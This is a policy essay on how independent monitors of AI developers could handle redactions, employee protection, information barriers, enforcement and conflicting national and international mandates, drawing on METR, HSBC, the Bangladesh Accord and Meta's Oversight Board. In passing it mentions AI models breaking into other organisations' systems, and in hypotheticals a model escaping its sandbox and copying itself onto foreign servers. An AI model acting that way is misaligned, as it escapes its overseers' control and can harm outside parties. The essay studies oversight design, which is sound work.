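A developer and its monitor could name a neutral referee with suitable clearance to help settle disputes over redactions. Judges already do something similar when they read disputed documents in private to decide whether one side must hand them over. The referee would compare the two versions against the agreed categories and rule within, say, ten working days. If the referee missed the deadline, the monitor would publish the report with the passage still redacted and a note that the dispute was unresolved. Without this rule, a developer could delay a damaging report by contesting every paragraph.

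When a developer redacts a document it publishes under California's SB 53, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full text for five years. The same duty would suit a monitor's reports, because an investigator could then check after an accident whether a redaction made for "security" had concealed a broken promise.

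Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read each report before publication but leave editorial control with the evaluators, who would state whether any cuts were material. They do not want a developer to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. That principle is harder to apply when an unfavourable fact is also commercially valuable, as METR found in November.

### METR's report on acceleration

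METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn from a heavily redacted report. The assessment took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It was separate from the work of METR's embedded team, and its rules gave Anthropic more freedom to redact. The company could remove any non-public information, whether or not it belonged to a category defined in advance.

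METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. According to Zvi, METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

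METR could still publish its overall conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and some of the supporting evidence. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, although there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

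Readers can check much less of the argument about future progress. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. If that is right, research could accelerate again. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, and METR disclosed that its understanding of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An outside economist or chip engineer might spot a constraint that METR missed, but the public version contains little information they could use to find one.

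METR's statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, acknowledges that the public must rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. The evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

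Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

His safety argument is a good reason not to publish the report, but a much weaker reason not to share it with a government agency that can keep a secret and does not build frontier models. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see the full report. A subpoena might work once, but a congressional committee can publish what it obtains and has no technical staff in place to assess the evidence. It would be better to give the monitor a standing right to share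 the unredacted version with a named agency.

The argument becomes strong again when the monitor reports to an international body. If the shared office of an AI agreement included officials from a rival power, sending them the evidence on algorithms could speed up that rival's research. The monitor would have to withhold the evidence and send only a conclusion, such as whether Anthropic had exceeded an agreed limit. The rival would then have to trust METR, as public readers do today. It could accept this more easily if inspectors it had chosen had also read the full report and were free to dissent.

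The missing evidence might have been left out even under the stricter terms of METR's embedded team. Anthropic lists information about computing and training among the things it considers commercially sensitive. The acceleration report depended on both, so even a narrow category could have covered its central evidence. Still, the arrangement passed an important part of the test, because METR published an unwelcome conclusion in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

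### Employees who talk to an outside monitor

A monitor can report only what it learns, and employees may keep quiet if they could be fired for talking to outsiders. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak, METR's contact in that investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said the company put nothing in writing and did not say which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

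Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang argued that the dismissals would discourage other employees from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

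OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI did not disclose what else had happened.

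Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. An employee whose job legitimately includes talking to METR can still send it a file that the company had good reason to withhold, and a company can use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Either way, other employees do not know exactly what they were allowed to share.

Existing law does not clearly fill the gap. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it, but it does not list outside assessors as recipients of these reports.

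The monitor's contract could add a safe harbour, a promise that employees who give the monitor information in good faith have not broken a confidentiality rule. The monitor would then be contractually responsible for protecting that information. The developer could still dismiss someone who sent the same file to a rival or a newspaper, but it should have to notify the monitor, with written reasons, before dismissing one of the monitor's contacts. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. This would help, but it doesn't protect employees if the company can later discipline them for what they said.

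### HSBC's monitor

A monitor of one private company, the bank HSBC, has already reported to authorities in two countries. In December 2012, HSBC admitted to US prosecutors that it had failed to guard against money laundering and had broken sanctions laws, and it agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. The prosecutors agreed to postpone the criminal charges for five years and then drop them if HSBC met its obligations, including accepting an independent monitor.

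HSBC had also given undertakings to its British regulator. According to the bank's annual reports, both these and the American agreement required a monitor, and one person filled both roles. Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor, was the monitor for the US Department of Justice. He was also a "skilled person" for the Financial Conduct Authority in London, meaning an outside expert whom the regulator can require under British financial law, and an independent consultant under an order from the US Federal Reserve.

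When the prosecutors' agreement expired in December 2017 and they dropped the charges, Cherkasky continued his work for the British regulator and the Federal Reserve. A monitor with two sources of authority can therefore keep working after losing one, but without the powers that source provided.

The public saw very little of what he found. Prosecutors filed a short summary in 2015, which described progress that was real but too slow. The full report was about 1,000 pages long, and the trial judge, John Gleeson, had prosecutors file it under seal. Hubert Dean Moore Jr., an HSBC mortgage customer from Pennsylvania, wrote to the court asking to see it. In 2016, Gleeson ruled that the public had a right to a redacted version.

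HSBC and the US government both appealed, and in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA* (2017) a federal appeals court reversed the decision. The public has a right to see "judicial documents", meaning those relevant to a court's work, but the appeals judges held that Cherkasky's report was not one. Prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and unless there are signs of misconduct, a court has no general power to supervise how they carry out an agreement like HSBC's. The trial judge therefore had no supervisory role, so the report was not relevant to his work, even though it was in his files.

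The judges decided only that this route to publication was closed, not whether secrecy was wise. Journalists later tried freedom-of-information law. In *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), another appeals court sent their case back because the lower court had not properly examined whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm. A monitor's founding terms should therefore include its right to publish, because a citizen who asks for the report afterwards may spend years in court.

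Officials had respectable reasons for resisting publication. The report could have shown criminals where HSBC's controls were weak, and bank employees might have been less candid if they expected their words to be published. Both concerns apply to AI developers. A published account of a hole in Calder's sandbox could even help the next model tested there to exploit it.

The HSBC arrangement is an encouraging precedent for reporting to two governments, but it was an easy case. Britain and the United States are allies, and both wanted HSBC to catch money launderers. Neither feared that the other would gain a competitive advantage from the report. The United States and China could not share a report on AI research as comfortably, because each might fear that the other would use it to improve its own AI.

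### When a barrier encourages disclosure

A monitor with two mandates might adopt an information barrier, a rule that stops people from using what they learn under one mandate for the other. METR already has a different kind of barrier, which protects Anthropic's secrets. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A barrier between mandates needs a stronger justification because it would protect a developer from penalties.

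Suppose staff at Calder, an invented AI developer, discover a fault in its safety controls that also breaches the international agreement. Repairing the fault costs $2 million. If the team that checks compliance with the agreement hears of it, Calder pays a $30 million penalty. If Calder hides the fault, there is a 25% chance that someone discovers it, and Calder then loses $40 million in penalties and business. Assume that Calder considers only its average cost.

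| Calder's choice | Expected cost in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Hide the fault | 0.25 × 40 = 10 |
| Disclose it behind a barrier | 2 |
| Disclose it with an even chance that the monitor passes it on | 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17 |

With a barrier in place, Calder tells the monitor about the fault and repairs it, because 2 is less than 10. Calder stays silent if there is no barrier, because 17 is more than 10. Both of the monitor's teams would then know less because the monitor was willing to share information.

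Instead of using a barrier, the member states could reduce the penalty for faults that the developer discloses itself. If the reduced penalty is P, Calder discloses when 2 + 0.5P is less than 10, so P must be below 16, a cut of nearly half. The monitor could also get better at finding hidden faults. If the chance of discovery is p, Calder discloses when 40p is more than 17, so p must be above 0.425. Combining the two remedies requires less of each. With a penalty of 20, Calder's expected loss from disclosing is 12, so a chance of discovery just above 0.3 is enough.

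In an international agreement, the discount has an advantage over the barrier because the other governments still hear about some breaches. Under a complete barrier, they would be paying for a monitor that was forbidden to tell them about breaches it knew of. A rival that later learned the monitor had known of a breach might reasonably conclude that the monitor had helped Calder hide it.

American aviation combines the two approaches. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

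The rule that keeps findings behind a barrier needs an exception for imminent danger. Suppose the fault has let a model copy itself onto servers in another country. A monitor that respected the barrier could not warn the people able to disconnect those servers. The figures of 2, 10 and 17 include only Calder's costs, so they leave out the harm this could do to everyone else.

A narrow exception would do little to discourage ordinary disclosure. If Calder thinks there is a one in ten chance that a routine finding will cross the barrier, its expected loss from disclosure is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5, still less than 10. But when Calder knows that a fault falls under the exception, it expects the full penalty, and its expected loss from disclosure rises to 32. Calder therefore has the strongest reason to hide the faults that other countries most need to know about.

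To reverse this, the agreement would have to cut the penalty for promptly reporting an imminent danger to below 8, or raise the chance of discovery above 0.8. Relying on such a high chance of discovery would be optimistic, given that Anthropic at first failed to notice its own models breaking into other organisations' systems. A very small penalty for the report itself is more realistic, and the member states could still punish Calder for any delay. The monitor should decide whether to invoke the exception, because Calder's managers might spend the first hours hoping to recover the model before anyone noticed.

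## Enforcement after a breach is found

Calder's managers, its board and the member states' shared office now know that three engineers used a model before it had passed its security tests, but they don't have to do anything about it yet. Someone must be able to make Calder act, though it need not be the monitor.

### Four separate powers

Enforcement involves four powers: finding that a breach occurred, ordering a remedy, stopping an activity, and punishing the company. Each can belong to a different body.

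The monitor alone should issue the verdict, because a verdict that managers or ministers could change would convince nobody. It should share control of the repair with the company. The monitor can require a repair plan, set a deadline and decide whether the repair works, but Calder's engineers should choose the repair because they know the system better. If the monitor designed Calder's new usage log, for example, it would later have to judge its own work.

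Stopping a training run or a release can cost a developer more than a fine, and the developer can't recover the lost time if the finding was wrong. A regulator or a board committee should therefore usually make that decision after hearing from the company, though the monitor's finding can trigger it. For example, a rule could bar Calder from releasing a model while a serious finding is open, unless the regulator agrees.

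Emergencies justify a narrow exception. American mine inspectors who find an imminent danger can order people out of the mine at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. Calder's monitor could have a similar power to freeze one model, and the freeze would lapse after 72 hours unless the regulator extended it.

The monitor should not punish anyone. Engineers will say less to a person who can fine their employer, and a body that has imposed a fine is reluctant to admit that its finding was mistaken. The European Commission's defeat over its Microsoft trustee also shows the risk of giving a public authority's powers to a private body without a clear law.

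### Seven steps from repair to referral

Except in an emergency, a monitor would start with the cheapest step and move on when it fails.

| Step | Cost to the company | Likely speed | Mandate it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remediation plan | Staff time and the repair itself | Hours to weeks | Both |
| Board escalation | Embarrassment for managers, perhaps a delayed release | Days to weeks | Mainly internal |
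| Public notice | Lost trust, customers or share value | Days, once any dispute over redactions ends | Both |
| Contractual penalty | A sum or loss of business agreed beforehand | Weeks, if the company does not dispute it | Either, depending on the contract |
| Arbitration | Legal fees, and whatever the arbitrators award | Often more than a year | Either, depending on the contract |
| Regulator's order | Fines, compulsory repairs or a halt | Days in an emergency, years if the company appeals | Either, depending on the law |
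| Referral to states | Possibly nothing, or the loss of foreign markets and chips | Months to years | International |

A private request for repairs can work quickly. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that had left some of the company's AI agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused. The bug also presumably cost little to fix, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would respond if the repair meant delaying a profitable model.

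Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee accountable for responding to a finding. That employee may want to play the finding down, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive repair. The board has that authority, but Charnock and colleagues don't specify which findings should reach it, so a contract would have to. At Calder, a finding could go to the board if a repair deadline is missed, if the finding is of a serious breach and is disputed, or if a manager approved the breach.

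The company's published response connects these private steps to public pressure. Charnock and colleagues propose that it include the plan, name who will carry out each repair, and explain any refusals. Evaluators could set deadlines for repairs and later check the results. If Calder promised to connect the engineers' tool to the usage log by Friday, the monitor could check the connection on Monday. Evaluators who visit only twice a year might not discover a missed deadline for months.

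To deter a breach, a contractual penalty has to exceed the developer's gain, because the monitor might not notice the breach. If early use of the model was worth $4 million to Calder and the monitor had an even chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. But American courts tend to reject contractual penalties far above the loss the parties could have expected. A monitor loses almost nothing when Calder breaks a safety rule, so a court might not enforce a large payment to the monitor. Giving customers a right to cancel their contracts would be easier to defend.

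If the company disputes the penalty, the parties can go to arbitration, where private judges they have agreed to obey decide the case. A regulator can act without the company's agreement but needs a statute. The European Commission can already fine a developer, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House accord has no announced enforcement mechanism.

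An evaluator could also take a concern to a government under an existing contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in cases such as possible violations of law or imminent threats to safety, the evaluator write a largely unredacted report for a government body named in the contract. They expect this to be difficult to establish while developers host evaluators voluntarily. As a fallback, they suggest protecting individual evaluators who blow the whistle from retaliation by both the developer and their own employer.

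### The Bangladesh Accord

The garment industry has already turned private safety promises into enforceable ones. On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building that housed several garment factories, collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing 1,129 people. The industry already had audits, but they had not prevented such disasters. *Firm participation in voluntary regulatory initiatives* (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2020) notes that an auditor had visited the Tazreen Fashion factory only weeks before a fire killed at least 117 people there in November 2012.

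Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract covering the factories that supplied the brands. A steering committee ran it, with up to three seats each for unions and companies and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a company, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

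The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it. The brands then had to make the factory complete the repairs by fixed deadlines and help it afford them, either by negotiating suitable prices or by other means such as loans. A factory that refused to cooperate received a warning and eventually lost the brand's business. According to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), in practice this meant losing every brand in the programme.

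When the inspectors recommended evacuating a building, they sent the recommendation to a government review panel, which could overturn it only by unanimous decision. One of the Accord's own engineers was among those who had to agree, so the Accord could in effect block a reversal.

The brands' own promises were enforceable too. A union could take a complaint about a brand to the steering committee, which had 21 days to rule. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. The brands paid for the whole system in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, each up to $500,000 a year.

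### What the inspectors got repaired

By March 2018, inspectors had found 131,953 hazards at 1,621 factories and verified that 97,235 of them, or 74%, had been repaired. Anner reports that the Accord had cut off 96 factories for failing to make repairs and found 50 buildings so weak that workers had to leave temporarily. The Accord employed 94 engineers and spent about $11 million a year.

In the same month, 1,247 factories were behind the schedule the contract required, and 823 still lacked adequate fire detection and alarms. NYU Stern (2017) found that after four years only 79 factories had passed their final inspections, about 3.5% of those that had started repairs under the Accord or the Alliance, a rival programme set up mainly by American companies. Repairs cost an estimated $250,000 to $350,000 per factory. The low pass rate understates the progress made, because a single unfinished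 repair kept a factory from passing. By Anner's count, 795 Accord factories had fixed at least 90% of the hazards found in their first inspection.

Factories under the Bangladeshi government's own programme did much worse. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that only 14% of 754 such factories had fixed more than half of their problems. The comparison probably overstates the Accord's effect, because its factories had large foreign customers who could help pay for repairs and threaten to leave, although that threat was also the Accord's main tool.

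The Accord could cut off 96 factories, but the brands could hardly have dropped the 1,247 that were late without wrecking their own supply and many workers' livelihoods. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so customers might find it just as hard to drop even one.

### Two cases against brands

In July and October 2016, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought arbitration claims against two fashion brands. They argued that the brands had neither made their suppliers finish repairs on time nor ensured that the suppliers could afford them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the three arbitrators took office in February 2017 and decided in September 2017 that they could hear the claims. They allowed publication of basic facts about the cases but kept the brands' names confidential.

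Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The first settled in December 2017, promising repairs and "substantial funds" for them, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* (2017). The second settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories, and the rest went to a fund supporting workers in global supply chains.

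Spread evenly, the repair money came to about $13,000 per factory, around a twentieth of the estimated cost of full repairs. The claim itself may have had a larger effect than the money. When the unions filed the second case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs. According to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018), one supplier went from about 50% complete to more than 90% in the following year, although many others stayed near 50%. IndustriALL was a party to the case and had reason to present it as a success. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the parties confirmed that the brands had met the terms.

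Arbitration produced money and repairs, but the two settlements took about 17 and 15 months. AI developers may release several models in that time. Arbitration of AI commitments would need interim orders, so that an arbitrator could suspend a disputed activity within days and rule on the dispute later.

### Why companies signed

Before Rana Plaza, labour groups had proposed a similar binding programme that needed at least four companies, but only two joined. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, signed after an ABC News story showed how little it knew about its suppliers, and the German retailer Tchibo followed. Gap negotiated for months but refused to make its commitments binding, according to WSR Network (2017).

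The collapse made the companies reconsider their position. Campaigners set a deadline of May 15, and Clean Clothes Campaign's *Global support for Bangladesh factory safety surpasses one million* describes the petitions that pressed brands to meet it. Unions negotiated with H&M, the largest buyer from Bangladesh, while campaigners prepared to attack it publicly if the talks failed. H&M was among the first to sign. According to the International Accord, 40 companies were original signatories, and 220 had signed by July 2015.

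Gap still stayed out, though The Business of Fashion quoted its spokeswoman as saying that it was "ready to sign on" if the binding arbitration provision changed. Ahlquist and Mosley used American customs records and found that companies were more likely to join the Accord or the Alliance if they had consumer brands, were publicly traded, or imported more from Bangladesh. Companies based in the United States were much less likely to join, especially the Accord.

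AI developers are exposed to the same kind of pressure to sign a similar agreement, because they have famous products and some are selling shares to the public. But most are American, and the garment brands accepted arbitration only after more than a thousand people had died.

An AI agreement would also need someone to sue over breaches, as the unions did. The inspectors did not sue the brands, and the brands had little reason to sue each other. Calder's agreement could give the right to sue to a body representing employees or the public, with the monitor supplying evidence. It could also give rival developers that right, although they might prefer to overlook one another's breaches.

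### When the host state objects

No contract with the brands could protect the Accord from Bangladesh's High Court, which ordered it to stop operating in the country by November 30, 2018. The order would have closed its Dhaka office and limited its ability to inspect thousands of factories, according to a Guardian report reproduced in *Bangladesh set to eject Accord following court issued restraining order* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). During the appeal, the government argued that the Accord should continue only under constraints that campaigners said would end its independence.

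Judges repeatedly extended the deadline while the two sides talked. In May 2019 the Accord agreed to hand its work to a new organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, in which factory owners would share control with brands and unions. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord achievements secured* reports that the new body would keep the inspections, complaints system and public reports. The court allowed 281 days for the transition.

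Inspections and repairs have continued since. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards found at 1,773 factories by June 30, 2026, with 81% verified as repaired. The host state did not end the programme, but factory owners gained a say in running the body that inspects them.

A treaty would give a monitor firmer standing in the host state but make enforcement less direct, because treaties mostly bind states. If Calder exceeds the cap on computation, its host state is not automatically responsible for the company's conduct. The state breaks the agreement if it fails in its own duties, such as outlawing, investigating and punishing oversized training runs. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, each member must make it a crime for people and companies under its authority to do what the treaty forbids the state to do.

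The rival government therefore has to complain about the host state, which may want to protect Calder. The company might pay a lot of tax or supply the armed forces, and officials might even have asked for the larger run. To protect the company, officials could impose a token fine, classify the evidence or interpret the cap generously. Each of these is harder to challenge than an open refusal to obey the treaty.

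Referring a breach to other states can take years. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. For AI, referral to the Council may not work at all, because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto its resolutions.

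Member states could agree on their responses in advance. If the monitor confirmed a breach and Calder's host state did not act within 30 days, the other states could block Calder's products, stop selling it chips, or train a model of equal size themselves. Training their own model would be quick and need no court, but it would add a second dangerous training run. Trade restrictions are safer, though they work only if the other states control something Calder needs.

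Calder could also sign a contract with bodies in other member states and accept arbitration, as the brands did. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which requires their courts to recognise foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. A body that won an award could then pursue Calder's property abroad even if Calder's own government was protecting the company. Courts may still refuse to enforce an award that violates their country's public policy, and a host state might forbid Calder to sign such a contract.

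A financial penalty would leave Calder with the oversized model, so the remedy should require Calder to delete the model or lock it away until the member states agree on its use. There is a domestic precedent in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, which required the photo company to delete models it had developed with users' photos, after the commission accused it of misleading users about facial recognition. Deleting a frontier model would be harder to verify, because one hidden copy would defeat the order.

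### Whether a power to halt would cost the monitor its access

Developers can currently decide how much an evaluator sees. A developer that fears the evaluator might stop a release has good reason to show it less, and its lawyers will tell employees to be careful about what they say. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the possibility of a report to the government could make developers less willing to take part. Gap's refusal to accept arbitration supports their concern.

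Some argue that plentiful access is worth little if the company can ignore what the monitor finds. Clean Clothes Campaign (2017) says that nearly every mass-fatality disaster in Bangladesh's garment industry happened in factories that industry auditors had repeatedly inspected. The campaign was advocating binding rules, but the Tazreen audit fits its account. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues that decisions by AI oversight bodies "must carry real consequences". Zvi doubts that even mandatory risk reports would have much force, because he does not know how to write a requirement that a determined company could not game.

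Both sides could be right about the direction of the effect and still disagree about its size. Suppose a monitor with no power to halt has enough access to find 80% of serious breaches, and the developer properly repairs half of those. The monitor then secures repairs for 40% of all serious breaches. If a power to halt raised the repair rate to 90%, the monitor would secure more repairs as long as it still found more than about 44% of breaches. It could therefore lose a good deal of access and still get more breaches repaired. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI developer.

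The trade-off depends heavily on whether the developer can refuse inspections. Factory owners in Bangladesh could not keep the Accord's inspectors out without risking the loss of their largest customers. If a law gave a monitor a fixed right to enter Calder, the company could not cancel visits to avoid being ordered to halt. Employees might still be less candid with an interviewer who could order a halt, which is a reason to give someone else the final decision.

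Anthropic's own proposals separate the roles this way. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June 2026 legislative framework would have independent evaluators review developers' risk reports, while the law would authorize blocking risky models and set civil penalties for false statements. No American regulator yet has a general power to block risky models. Until one does, a monitor at a company like Calder would do best to bargain first for access and for a rule that the board must publish its reasons whenever it releases a model despite an open finding.

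## When the two mandates conflict

Even with good access to Calder and a regulator ready to act on its findings, a monitor may find that the company cannot satisfy both its own framework and the international agreement. Three kinds of conflict can cause this. In a conflict of rules, Calder must break one rule to obey the other. In a conflict of standards, the same facts satisfy one standard but not the other. In a conflict of laws, one state forbids what another state or an international body requires.

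### Three conflicts at Calder

Suppose Calder finds a dangerous fault in a model that customers already use. Its framework requires it to retrain any such model within 30 days to remove the fault. The agreement's cap of 10²⁵ operations also covers later training of the same model. Calder has already spent 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations on this model, and the repair would take another 8 × 10²³, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, or 4% over the cap.

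This conflict exists only because the framework requires a particular repair. If it only barred Calder from keeping a faulty model in use, Calder could withdraw the model and obey both texts. Two bans rarely conflict, since a company can usually obey both by doing nothing. Developers could therefore avoid many of these conflicts by writing their safety rules as conditions for using a model. Withdrawal can still cause harm, though, since a hospital might depend on the model.

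The two mandates can set conflicting standards. Suppose a new model escapes its sandbox but reaches only another of Calder's own servers. The model has failed the framework's security tests, but Calder has nothing to report if the agreement defines a serious incident as one that affects somebody else's systems. Calder can comply with both texts by keeping the model out of use and filing no report. The monitor's job is harder, because readers could take "no reportable incident" to mean that the model is safe, and a rival government that sees "failed" could suspect a cover-up. The monitor should publish both verdicts and state which test each one is based on.

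Calder has no such way out when laws conflict. Suppose a model reaches another company's servers through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Calder has 72 hours to describe the incident to the member states' shared office, which employs people from several countries. The host state's intelligence service then classifies the flaw, and telling a foreigner about it becomes a crime. Calder's staff risk prison if they file a full report, but without one Calder misses a deadline that its host state promised other governments it would enforce.

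### How Meta's Oversight Board uses two sets of norms

Meta's Oversight Board already judges one company against both the company's rules and international norms. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), members decide whether Meta's action was consistent with Meta's content policies and values. They must also pay "particular attention" to human rights norms protecting free expression. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, in its *Special Collection of the Case Law on Freedom of Expression* (2022), takes this to mean that the company's rules are the main test.

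In practice the Board gives human rights more weight than that. Meta has promised to respect the United Nations' guiding principles for business, and the Board relies on that promise to apply Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds only states. Under Article 19, a restriction on speech must be clear enough for people to follow, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

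The Oversight Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could violate the law. Meta must also consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts in a similar context. Meta can decline the Board's policy recommendations, but it must consider them and explain its response publicly. Meta cannot amend the charter without a majority of the Board and a majority of the trustees who oversee the Board's funding, but it can still rewrite the content policies that the Board applies.

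The two sources diverged in the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025). In late 2024, two Facebook users posted speeches by leaders of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the rebel group that was about to overthrow Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The UN Security Council had listed HTS as a terrorist group. In one speech, a commander told Assad's forces that they could only die, flee or defect. Meta removed both posts within minutes under a policy against sharing a listed group's messages. The policy allows exceptions for purposes such as news reporting and condemnation if the user makes the purpose clear.

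The Board agreed that both posts broke both this policy and the one against calls for violence. But a majority found that Meta's human rights responsibilities required it to leave them up. Assad's government controlled the traditional media, civilians needed to know where the fighting was heading, and two bystanders sharing the speeches were unlikely to cause more violence. A minority disagreed because the posts relayed orders to kill and contained little that would help civilians stay safe.

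The majority could reach this result within Meta's own rules, which include a "newsworthiness allowance" for posts that break a rule but are valuable enough to the public to outweigh the risk of harm. Meta granted only 32 of these allowances between June 2023 and June 2024, but the Board could order Meta to restore the posts under one. A monitor would have much less room to reach a result like this under an AI safety framework or a treaty with no comparable exception.

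Meta agreed to restore both posts within seven days but conceded much less on policy. The Board had asked it to study how the ban on relaying messages affects civilians in wartime. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta replied that it did not expect to do formal research, called the recommendation "implemented in part", and said it would provide no further updates. It promised only to assess whether it could relax the ban during crises, so the policy that caused the dispute remained.

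The Oversight Board's two sources also conflicted, less visibly, in *Posts Displaying South Africa's Apartheid-Era Flag* (2025). All the members thought that two nostalgic posts broke one of Meta's policies, but a majority held that removing them would be disproportionate. Meta had left the posts up because it saw no violation. The Board upheld Meta's decision for a different reason, so the outcome alone doesn't reveal the conflict.

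Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, recommend similar bodies for AI developers in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, with irrevocable funding and published reasons. They count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations by the Board, and report that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That figure may overstate how much Meta has adopted, because Meta used the words "in part" for a study it declined to carry out.

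The analogy with an AI monitor is limited in several ways. Meta chose to accept human rights norms, and no rival government loses anything when the Board prefers one source to the other. Meta can restore a post, but Calder cannot undo an oversized training run. The Board also avoids conflicts of laws rather than resolving them. It declines cases in which its decision could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions, and it does not enforce local law.

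The Oversight Board's future also depends on Meta. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028. The Board has sought work with AI companies, but Quartz (2026) reports that Meta has not moved that process forward.

### The order that switched off two models

AI developers came close to a conflict of laws in June 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order followed reports of a way around the models' safeguards against misuse in hacking. It covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not block only foreigners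 at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and four days later lifted the whole order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban had also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries. An international monitor would have needed a licence before its foreign inspectors at Anthropic could access either model.

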